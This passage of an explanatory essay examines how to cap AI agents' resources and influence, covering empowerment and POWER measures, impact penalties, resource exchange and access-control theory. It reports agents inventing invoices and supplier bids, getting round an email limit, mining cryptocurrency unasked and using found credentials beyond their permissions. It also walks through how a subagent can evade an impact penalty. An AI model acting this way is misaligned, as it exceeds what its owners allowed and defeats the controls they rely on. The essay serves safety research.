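E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the later reading. I(A; S′ | s) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. In a world without chance, an agent that can bring about any of eight distinguishable results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. An agent whose actions all have the same result has zero bits.

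Empowerment looks promising as the basis for a cap because it depends on what the agent could do, not on its goals, and bits from independent switches add up. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) computes empowerment over only the action sequences that the agent's initial budget permits. As with worst-case impact, a smaller budget can't raise the result. But a check against the initial budget would miss any sequence that the agent could complete only with resources it gained along the way.

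The main problem with empowerment is that it counts possible results without weighing how much they matter. A light switch and a detonator each offer two results, so each provides 1 bit. Empowerment also counts only influence the agent can observe, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. Being able to crash a distant server adds nothing to an agent's empowerment if it can't see the crash. An owner would do better to measure the agent's influence with their own sensors.

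Trivial influence can inflate the figure as well. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a person who is getting help from a robot. They construct cases in which the most empowering interface gives the person control over many things that are irrelevant to every goal they might have, while making all those goals unattainable. They compare empowerment with a measure based on success:

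individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they tried, with an optional discount for delay. The sum is over all candidate goals, and an exponent ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliable success. For goals that exclude one another and a fixed number of steps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment is at least as large as a quantity that rises with individual power. Applied to an agent instead of a person, the result implies that low enough empowerment limits how many such goals the agent could reliably attain. It doesn't rule out a large impact, because an agent with a detonator could have one by attaining a single goal.

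Calculating empowerment also requires a model of the world. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) writes this model as p(x′|x, a), the probability of each next state x′ given the present state x and the action a. Nobody has such a model for an agent with a web browser. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses text records of agents' runs. Its estimate averages over the situations and actions that the agent's own policy produces, so an agent that could do a great deal but holds back may get a low score. The estimate therefore measures the influence an agent exerts, whereas a cap that holds for every goal has to limit the influence available to the agent.

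### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the source of the theorem about shuffled rewards that Thorstad criticises, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent could expect to collect starting from state s. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less each later step counts. E is the average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

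Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can choose which of two states to stay in for good, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1). A second independent switch doubles the choices from two to four but raises POWER only from 2/3 to 4/5, so the POWER from separate switches can't be added together as bits can.

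Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives better answers than empowerment in some simple worlds. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the agent looks an odd or an even number of steps ahead. They accept that a different definition of empowerment might fix this.

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals it averages over. If shutdown is the only state with a reward, shutdown has the highest POWER. The owner doesn't need to know this particular agent's goal, but does need to choose the distribution, and that choice determines whether a detonator counts for more than a light switch.

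Calculating POWER requires a list of states, the results of every action in each state, and the best policy for every goal. The result can still be odd, because it counts policies the agent doesn't know about. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, for example, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example there are five final states, and the agent can reach two of them only through actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it knows how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. Its permissions never change, so the increase comes entirely from information, which is the resource the owner is least able to measure.

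### Penalties for having an impact

Other researchers measure influence in order to build a penalty into the agent's objective. In the scheme that Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe, the agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. They compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Since every act moves some atoms, and the differences spread, they have to choose which differences count. One proposal, "twenty billion questions", describes the world through a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of answers. The AI doesn't have to measure all these things, but its model has to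 predict them with and without itself.

Choosing which world to compare with is also a problem. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that an agent that tries to stay close to the world in which it never acted has a reason to undo its earlier effects, even if undoing them does harm. Comparing each action with doing nothing from now on avoids this, but doing nothing is a poor standard for a self-driving car entering a bend.

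Attainable utility preservation, which Turner introduced in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, penalises changes in what the agent could achieve. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, and the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose the purchasing agent has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If opening a credit line would let it score 14 and 11, the penalty is (4 + 1)/20 = 0.25. If spending its last euros would let it score only 8 and 9, the penalty is (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15, because the penalty counts lost abilities as well as gained ones.

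Turner uses the example of money, where the measure is how many more dollars the agent could get within, say, a year if it acted optimally, not how many it already has. This covers access to money that a cap on holdings would miss. He also suggests a unit, the impact of making a single paperclip, and a budget of a set number of units.

Like a penalty on spending, this budget constrains the agent only if it is part of the agent's goal. The agent also calculates the budget with its own model of the world, which must predict the best achievable result on every auxiliary goal after every action. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent would have an incentive to alter this model to make its impact appear low.

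Somebody also has to choose the weight of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system is running and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee is useful for frequent small mistakes but doesn't rule out a single enormous one. Turner reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that his method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life. He adds that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

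### The subagent objection

Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to keep its measured power constant while something it has built becomes powerful. In his example, from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent on a grid must get a robot onto a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and it receives a penalty whenever an action changes its ability to do so, compared with doing nothing for one turn. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, lie nearby.

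While the agent assembles the subagent, its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so there is no penalty. It programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then carry out any plan the agent chooses, and it attaches the legs last. Switching the subagent on also incurs no penalty, because the subagent can't interfere with the agent during those two turns. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also the baseline its actions are compared with, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

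In more complicated worlds, the agent could program the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep each auxiliary score the same while the agent pursues that auxiliary goal, and to act freely otherwise. This resembles Kerviel's invented trades because the controlled figure includes an entry that offsets a real increase in influence.

Comparing the agent's world with one in which it never acted closes part of the gap. The subagent can then go close to the red button, where the agent itself would incur a penalty, but it can't press the button without raising the agent's measured score. Armstrong argues that a restriction on having the power to do something has become a restriction on doing it. The agent must also give up control of the subagent, because if it could order the subagent onto the red button, the penalty would count that order as one of the agent's own options.

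Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. An agent that gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs the penalty. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much this matters. One compared it to asking who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would need a lot of detail about its environment. Turner replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction. His evidence is encouraging for ordinary side effects, but it may not extend to subagents, because an agent in a small game may have no way to build one. A reader also suggested dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalising any high auxiliary score, but recognised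 that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from getting good at the auxiliary goals.

Naiff and Goel observe that the objection doesn't affect twenty billion questions in the same way, because that measure concerns changes in the world no matter who makes them. They add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a subagent.

A cap on a countable resource can also apply no matter who is acting. The bank deducts a payment from the €5,000 whether it was made by the agent or by a program the agent wrote, so a subagent that depends on the card can only share the agent's budget. The subagent escapes the cap if it can earn or use money where no meter tracks it. The owner should therefore meter the resource itself, not the program that first received it.

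## Can an agent exchange what it has for what is capped?

Suppose the purchasing agent's owner caps its computing at 10 processor-hours but leaves it a company card. If the agent can rent a server with the card, the cap limits only the hours that come from the owner. The objection applies to every cap on a single resource, because such a cap limits the agent's total only if the agent can't turn an uncapped resource into the capped one. Besides buying the capped resource, the agent might sell something, do paid work, or substitute one tool for another.

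### Working out the effective limit

Say the card has $100 on it and an hour of processor time costs $2. The agent can buy 50 hours, so its effective limit is 10 + 100/2 = 60 hours, six times the cap. In general,

effective limit = B + Σ rⱼ × eⱼ.

B is the cap, rⱼ is the amount the agent has of some other resource j, and eⱼ is the exchange rate, or how many units of the capped resource the agent can get for one unit of j. When an exchange takes several steps, the rates multiply. If the agent also has four gift vouchers that it can sell for $20 each, and each dollar buys half an hour, then each voucher is worth 20 × ½ = 10 hours, and the effective limit rises to 100 hours.

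The formula assumes the rates stay the same however much the agent exchanges. If its purchases push the price up, it gets fewer hours than the formula predicts, so the figure is still an upper bound. If sellers give bulk discounts, the owner has to use the best rate available at any quantity in the formula. The formula also assumes the agent can't exchange resources in a circle and end up with more than it started with.

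The budget in the formula impact ≤ gain × budget should be this effective limit. If an hour of computing can do at most 3 units of harm, an owner who looks only at the cap will calculate a ceiling of 30 units, but the agent could do up to 180.

Exchange rates can also change quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*, the price of a million tokens from Anthropic's models fell from $2.65 in May 2026 to $0.62 in October. So $100 bought about 38 million tokens in May and about 161 million in October. If an owner had set a dollar budget in May and left it unchanged, the number of tokens the agent could buy would have more than quadrupled by October.

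The rates also depend on whether the agent has the technology to make the exchange, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares count that technology as a resource too. The purchasing agent needs a cloud account to spend its $100 on server hours. If it has no other way to rent a server, the owner can cut the exchange rate to zero by withholding the account.

### When the exchange pays for itself

Now suppose each hour of computing lets the agent do $3 worth of paid work, which buys 1.5 more hours at $2 an hour. If the agent spends everything it earns on computing, its supply grows by half in every round, from 10 hours to 15, then 22.5. After ten rounds it has 10 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 577 hours, about 58 times its original allowance, and it has used about 1,133 hours along the way.

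Let r be the number of hours that the agent can buy with the earnings from one hour, after paying its other costs. If r is 1 or more, the agent can continue for ever. If r is less than 1, the total number of hours it can use is

B + Br + Br² + … = B/(1 − r).

An agent with r = 0.5 turns 10 hours into 20, and one with r = 0.9 turns them into 100. So even a business that doesn't cover its costs extends the budget, and when r is close to 1, small increases in r add many hours.

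A cap on how much computing the agent can hold may not stop the cycle. Suppose the owner checks after every round that the agent has no more than 10 unused hours. If the agent spends its earnings immediately and uses every hour it buys, it will have none left at any check. Enforcing the cap at every moment would stop the growth, but the agent could still use 10 hours, buy 10 more, and repeat this indefinitely.

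A total budget of 10 hours of gross use stops the agent after its tenth hour, because it counts every hour the agent uses without subtracting the hours it buys. A budget on net use (hours used minus hours bought) would repeat the mistake Société Générale made with Kerviel's desk. The agent would still have the $30 it earned, and a budget on hours doesn't limit what it does with the money.

### The Beanstalk attack

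Periodic checks can miss even a very large sum if someone borrows and repays it between checks. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let its depositors vote on its affairs and gave larger deposits more votes. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to buy enough votes to approve a transfer of the project's own funds to the attacker. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

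The attacker used flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender can lend a huge sum to a stranger without collateral.

The attacker held the borrowed billion only during the transaction. A rule that compared the attacker's balances before and after would have detected the stolen money, but only once it was gone, and would have missed the loan that made the theft possible. A limit on gross borrowing would have counted the full billion. A holding cap would also have worked if the software had enforced it at each step within the transaction.

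As far as anyone knows, no AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to the same lenders might also be able to hold, for an instant, thousands of times what it owns.

### Can today's agents earn more than they cost?

Several groups have given AI agents real money and told them to make more. Their results give some idea of r for an agent that pays for its computing by running a business.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, an unlocked Mac mini, and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on computing, more than their combined starting money of $2,100. They spent another $360 on purchases. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6 spent $58 on advertising and got 48 visitors and one unpaid order for $19.

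Three days is a short time to build a business, and the zero also depends on the organisers stepping in. Two of the agents sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431, nearly all from Qwen 3.8, which billed people for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. If the recipients had paid just over a quarter of the total, the seven agents would together have covered their costs.

Qwen also used money to get round a limit on emails. According to etailment, when it reached the sending limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to a second mailing service and sent 113 more messages. After that service suspended its account, it used payment requests through Stripe, a payments company, in place of messages.

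Agents have had longer to prove themselves in shops. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in business, opened one in San Francisco in April 2026. As Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes, it put an agent called Luna in charge, with a debit card and three human employees. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 of the money remained. The shop had taken about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the model. Luna's sales would barely have paid for its computing even if the stock, the wages and the rent of $7,500 a month had been free. It was also asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. (Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. One of the two reports may have confused the money lost with the money left.)

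Andon Labs also had an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an optimistic account two weeks into the experiment. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

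In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a shop that sold snacks and other goods in the company's offices. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic then gave the agent newer models, let it see what it had paid for its stock, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. After these changes, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. However, people still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and checked the agent's purchases, and most of the customers worked for Anthropic.

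Agents do far better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5, which holds the record, started with $500 and finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs, each using 60 to 100 million tokens. Andon Labs, which also built this test, estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Even at $10 per million tokens, the longest run would cost $1,000, less than a tenth of the simulated profit. If the customers had been real, r would have been above 10. It was far lower in the real shops, so a simulated exchange rate isn't a reliable guide for an owner.

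Good behaviour may also have held the real shops back. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while setting its record. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, praises Luna's kindness to its staff but, as etailment reports, points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

An agent can also try to make money by trading. In late 2025, the research lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures. According to HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, Qwen and DeepSeek made a profit and the other four models lost money, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost more than half of their $10,000. Six accounts over a few weeks can't separate skill from luck, and newer models might do better.

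Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test in which a team at Tsinghua University had ten AI models trade Chinese shares at past prices, from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The team hid the companies' identities so that the models couldn't rely on what they remembered. Five models beat the market index, and the best returned 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. The researchers then removed the part of each return that came from the general type of share the model had bought. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had gained from its choice of individual shares, by 0.2%. The other nine, including the one that returned 85.3%, had lost money on theirs.

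But an agent doesn't need skill to own an index fund, and the index itself rose by more than a third. Selling computing also takes little skill. Darkbloom, a network that rents out idle Macs, pays their owners for running AI models. Tom's Hardware estimates that one of Darkbloom's better-paid members would earn about $1.23 a day after the fall in token prices. That is under $4 in three days, but more than any of Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses earned.

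On this evidence, agents that run honest businesses don't yet earn enough to keep buying more computing. That is reassuring about likely behaviour, but a bound that holds for every goal must use the highest r that any feasible policy could reach, including policies that rely on fraud or theft. None of these trials measured that maximum, and in the one that came closest, the organisers voided the invoices.

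### Capping several resources at once

The most direct reply to the objection is to cap every resource the agent could exchange. The budget becomes a list, or vector, of limits, such as 10 hours of computing and $100, and the owner subtracts what each act uses from each limit. Renting an hour of computing uses $2 and 1 hour, so the agent has to stop at 10 hours even if it has money left.

Suppose a dollar spent on anything other than computing can do at most 1 unit of harm. The worst case is now 10 × 3 + 100 × 1 = 130 units, down from 180 when the agent could spend all its money on extra hours. In general,

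impact ≤ k₁B₁ + k₂B₂ + … + kₙBₙ,

where each B is the budget for one resource and each k is the gain from that resource. Every act with an impact must draw on at least one line. The resources must also not strengthen each other. If money and computing together can do more harm than the sum of what they do separately, the owner has to raise the gains to allow for it.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme with such a vector for agents that pass work to other agents. Its lines can include money, paid calls to other programs, disclosures to a particular recipient, and units of risk. Nobody can exchange budget on one line for another without a separately authorised conversion contract, so "a dollar cannot silently substitute for a risk unit".

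That rule governs entries in the ledger. It doesn't by itself stop an agent from renting a server with its dollars, because the money line allows payments. A gateway has to recognise that the payment also buys computing. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the gateway handles every protected act, and requests with the same effect get the same description. Under such a scheme, Qwen's emails, its second mailing service and its invoices could all have counted towards one limit on messages to strangers. But whoever wrote the descriptions would have had to realise that an invoice is a way of sending a message.

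Zhu and Wang assume that the system charges every protected act to the correct lines before the act happens. They also assume complete mediation, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent that has its own credentials or a hidden channel to the outside.

Separate lines make an agent less useful because money or time left on one line can't be used on another. If the purchasing agent runs out of hours with $80 left, it can't finish checking the stock, although $4 of computing might have been enough. The owner could raise the limit on every line, but that makes the worst case worse again. Zhu and Wang describe a similar problem when an owner divides a budget among several workers in advance. The division prevents the workers from spending the same dollar twice, but an idle worker's share may go unused.

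The owner could instead cap the total value of everything the agent has. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation in which an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, scores its agent on such a total. The score is the agent's cash plus the cost of all its unexpired stock, whether on a shelf, in the warehouse or in transit, so buying stock leaves it unchanged. The purchasing agent's total would be $120, which is $100 plus 10 hours at $2 each.

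If the owner caps one total, the agent can exchange resources as its work requires, and none are left unusable. However, it can again use 60 hours, and the owner has to update the valuations as prices change. Some things are also hard to value. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained over real goods on people's behalf and closed deals without asking anyone. To include such a deal in the total, the owner would need a price for every item that changed hands.

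### Friction and delay

Owners can also rely on exchanges being slow and costly. Fees, identity checks and human approval all reduce r. If they take 40% of the agent's earnings in the cycle above, r falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the agent's hours level off at a total of 100 instead of growing without limit. Anthropic kept its shopkeeper away from the payment interface for this kind of reason, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Entrepreneur reports that Luna offered to send an employee an advance on her wages through Venmo, a payment app, but didn't have a Venmo account.

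Delay is particularly effective against flash loans. If Beanstalk had given votes only to deposits at least a day old, a loan lasting one transaction would have brought no votes. But an agent that can wait will get through most other delays. If each round of the cycle takes a month instead of an hour, the 58-fold growth takes ten months.

These measures slow down honest work too. A café whose agent needs approval for every order may run out of milk while the manager is on holiday. The owner also can't count on these exchanges staying as difficult as they are today. An agent that earned back half of its token costs in May 2026 would have covered them twice over with the same earnings at October's prices. Competition may also reduce what agents earn, as it has for Darkbloom's members, but the owner controls neither the price of computing nor the pay for work.

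### Exchanges that leave no record

Some conversions involve no transaction, so a gateway has nothing to charge. An agent that is short of computing can improve its own program. If it cuts a job from 10 hours to 1, its 10 hours can now do what 100 did before. The improvement takes some computing once, but the agent benefits every time it runs the program. Better methods can replace hardware in the same way, and an agent may learn one by reading about it. The budget in the formula stays at 10 hours while the gain goes up, so an owner who estimated the gain before the improvement will have set the ceiling too low.

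Information can also replace money. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated start-up for a year but can see only its last 20 turns and a notepad. If it doesn't write down which clients are trying to exploit it, it keeps making the same expensive mistakes. One note may be worth thousands of dollars to the agent, but it doesn't appear in any account. An agent can also use its reputation to get credit, or receive resources as gifts without exchanging anything.

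Owners can reduce their exposure to such exchanges by capping the agent's actions as well as its resources. An agent limited to 20 emails a day can still send only 20 after it has improved its program, filled its notepad and found cheaper computing. But the cap doesn't prevent it from writing more persuasive emails.

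## Can a ban on acquiring resources be stated and checked?

Renting a server, selling a voucher and opening a second email account all leave an agent with something its owner didn't give it. An owner could try to forbid all such acts with a ban on acquiring resources, which would secure the argument's third premise, that the agent can't get more. For the ban to work, someone has to be able to say which acts count as acquiring and check that the system doesn't allow them.

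### What counts as acquiring

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a definition that fits their model of regions and resources. They call an action null if everything the agent gets back from a region was among the resources it put in:

resources returned ⊆ resources allocated.

Any other action is non-null. An agent limited to null actions could use up the resources it had but never gain more, so everything it ever did would have to draw on its starting resources.

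Ordinary work consists largely of non-null actions. If the purchasing agent spends €20 on a box of staples, it has a resource that it didn't put in, even though it is no richer. It also gains a resource when it reads a price list, when a supplier refunds €5 for a damaged parcel, and when the supplier gives it a login to track a delivery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that null actions produce nothing the agent can use in another region. A ban on all other actions would therefore forbid every step that prepares for work elsewhere, such as reading the price list to decide where to buy.

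If the ban counted only increases in the total value of what the agent has, it would allow the staples, but the owner would again have to put a price on things like the login.

### Three narrower bans

One repair is to list forbidden resources, such as new bank accounts, rented servers and credit. Software can check for most of these, but the list covers only what somebody thought to include. To hold Qwen to its email limit, for example, the list would have had to include both second mailing services and payment requests. The owner can instead allow only listed resources, but then the agent has to stop whenever it needs something harmless that the owner forgot to list.

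Another fix is to forbid whatever the task doesn't need, as Stix and colleagues advise. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. It can rule out resources that nobody foresaw. For example, it would forbid an agent stocking a cupboard from acquiring a second mailing service, because the task plainly doesn't require one.

A ban on acquiring more resources than a task needs works best when the task has a clear end. It is fairly easy to say what an agent needs to keep ten boxes of staples in stock. But if the task is to find the cheapest supplier in Europe, more computing might always turn up a cheaper one. An agent with such an open-ended task can truthfully say that almost any resource might help, so somebody has to decide how much a resource must help to count as needed.

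The owner could also require approval for each increase. This handles new cases without a complete list or a theory of need, but it takes up people's time, and a persuasive agent may get more than it should. Even an honest request can be hard to judge, because one grant may lead to others, and whoever approves it has to know what could follow to do so safely. Suppose the agent asks to edit a shared folder, and the accounts program keeps its settings there. The agent could then change the settings so that the program gives it the payroll.

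### The access matrix

Computer scientists studied this problem long before there were AI agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table, or access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object, such as a file, and subjects can be objects too. The cells list rights. A small part of the office's matrix might look like this:

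| | Price list | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | own, read | own, read |
| Purchasing agent | read | none |
| Accounts program | none | read |

Only commands can change the matrix. A command may first test whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it makes one or more changes, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. One command in the 1976 paper lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. The manager could use this command to let the agent read the payroll.

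Harrison and colleagues say that a command "leaks" a right when it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it. They stress that a leak isn't necessarily bad, since any interesting system lets people share things. The owner should therefore remove everyone trusted not to hand over payroll access, in this case the manager, from the matrix before asking whether the agent could get it. A right counts as leaked even if the same command immediately deletes it, because data may move in between. The Beanstalk attacker also needed borrowed money only briefly, for about as short a time.

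The paper's main theorem is that no general procedure can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe for a given right. The proof shows that the matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head over one of them, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

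The imitation works as follows.

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's state becomes another right, which belongs to the subject under the head.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. It tests for the right state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new ones.
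5. When the head moves past the last square used so far, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that decided safety for every matrix would therefore also decide whether any given machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

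Writing a separate procedure for each system doesn't always help either. Harrison and colleagues note that one fixed set of commands can simulate a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program. No procedure gives the right answer for every starting matrix under those commands.

The theorem is about whether a right can appear in any new cell, but an owner is more likely to ask about a particular object, such as the payroll. Tripunitara and Li show in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the construction the 1976 paper used to link the two questions is faulty. They supply a different one and show that no general procedure can answer the question about a particular object either.

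### What the proof leaves possible

The proof relies on commands that can keep creating subjects without limit. If no command creates anything, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a program could in principle check every reachable one. Even then, the check may be too slow to be practical. An office with 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 kinds of right has 600 possible entries, each present or absent, which makes 2⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues prove that the problem without creation is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. They think it probably takes exponential time.

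The question remains undecidable even if deletion is forbidden, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides that covers monotonic systems, where rights and subjects can't be removed once added. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for systems in which every command makes a single change. (Tripunitara and Li corrected a false assumption in the proof about how hard that case is.) But such systems can't have a single command that both creates a file and makes somebody its owner, and the 1976 paper calls them "not terribly realistic".

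An owner can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues draw a comparison with context-free grammars. No procedure can decide for every such grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write one for a programming language and prove that it is unambiguous. A program can also determine what can happen within a fixed number of commands, because there are finitely many cases to try. And an owner designing a system from the start can choose rules that make safety easy to check.

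### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system with such rules, called the take-grant model. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that its security is decidable in time proportional to the size of the system.

The model is a diagram in which points stand for subjects and objects, and arrows between them stand for rights. Two special rights, take and grant, let a subject copy other rights. The take right over the accounts program lets the purchasing agent copy any right the program has, and the grant right lets the agent give the program any right of its own. A subject can also create something new, with every right over it, and can give up rights. These four rules apply to everyone, and no owner can add others.

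When every point that holds rights is a subject, the agent can get read access to the payroll if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a subject that already has that access. A program can check this by following the arrows outward from the agent, visiting each one once. When passive objects can hold rights too, the condition is more complicated, but the check is still fast.

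The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose the accounts program can take rights from the agent, but the agent can't take any from the accounts program. The agent creates a helper program and has every right over it. The accounts program takes from the agent the right to grant things to the helper, then grants the helper read access to the payroll. The agent then takes that access from the helper. This requires the accounts program to cooperate, and the model assumes it will. Like the argument for caps, the test doesn't depend on what anybody in the system wants.

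The take-grant model, however, can't express many sensible policies. In the access matrix, a command can require an agent to have separate approvals from two managers before giving it access to the payroll. The take-grant model has no such conditions. It also can't limit a take arrow to particular rights, so an agent that may take the accounts program's access to invoices may also take that program's access to the payroll.

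An owner with stricter rules can still use the diagram as a cautious test, provided it includes an arrow for every way rights can move. If no chain connects the agent to the payroll, the agent can't get access. If there is a chain, the stricter rules might still block access, so the owner would have to look more closely.

### Do agents acquire resources unasked?

The formal results concern what an agent could obtain, but how often a ban will have to restrain agents depends on what they try to obtain without being asked.

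*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes an incident during training. The model was learning by trial and error, partly by running code in sandboxes, which are environments meant to be isolated from other systems. The cloud provider's firewall detected the training servers trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

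This account comes from the developers themselves, who don't say how many episodes there were or how much was mined. They describe the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools on its own, which would fit Omohundro's prediction. But they don't report any use the agent had for the proceeds, so the case is better evidence that agents can divert resources unasked than that they do so as a means to a further goal.

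The mining is also a useful test of the three bans. The processors were already in place for training, so a list that forbade renting new ones would have allowed it. A ban on using more than the task needed would have ruled it out. A rule requiring approval for any increase in resources would have covered it only if the developers had counted a new use of existing processors as an increase.

The motive is clearer in a case from *RSIGym*, by Meng, Du and colleagues (2026). They asked AI research agents to improve a smaller model, usually with $500 to spend on services such as training and testing. A central program checked every call to these services against the agent's permissions and remaining budget. The computing that ran the agent itself was billed separately, and the credentials for that computing were in the agent's working environment.

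In one run, the agent Claude Opus 5 found these credentials shortly after it started. It sent requests to about 14 models, although it had permission to use only one as a source of training data, and checked its balance before and after to see whether the requests cost it anything, which they didn't. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06. Meng and colleagues report no other such case, and their published results cover 41 other runs. The sum was tiny, but the researchers intervened before the agent had finished testing this access, and more models could have helped it with its task.

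### How well can agents acquire resources?

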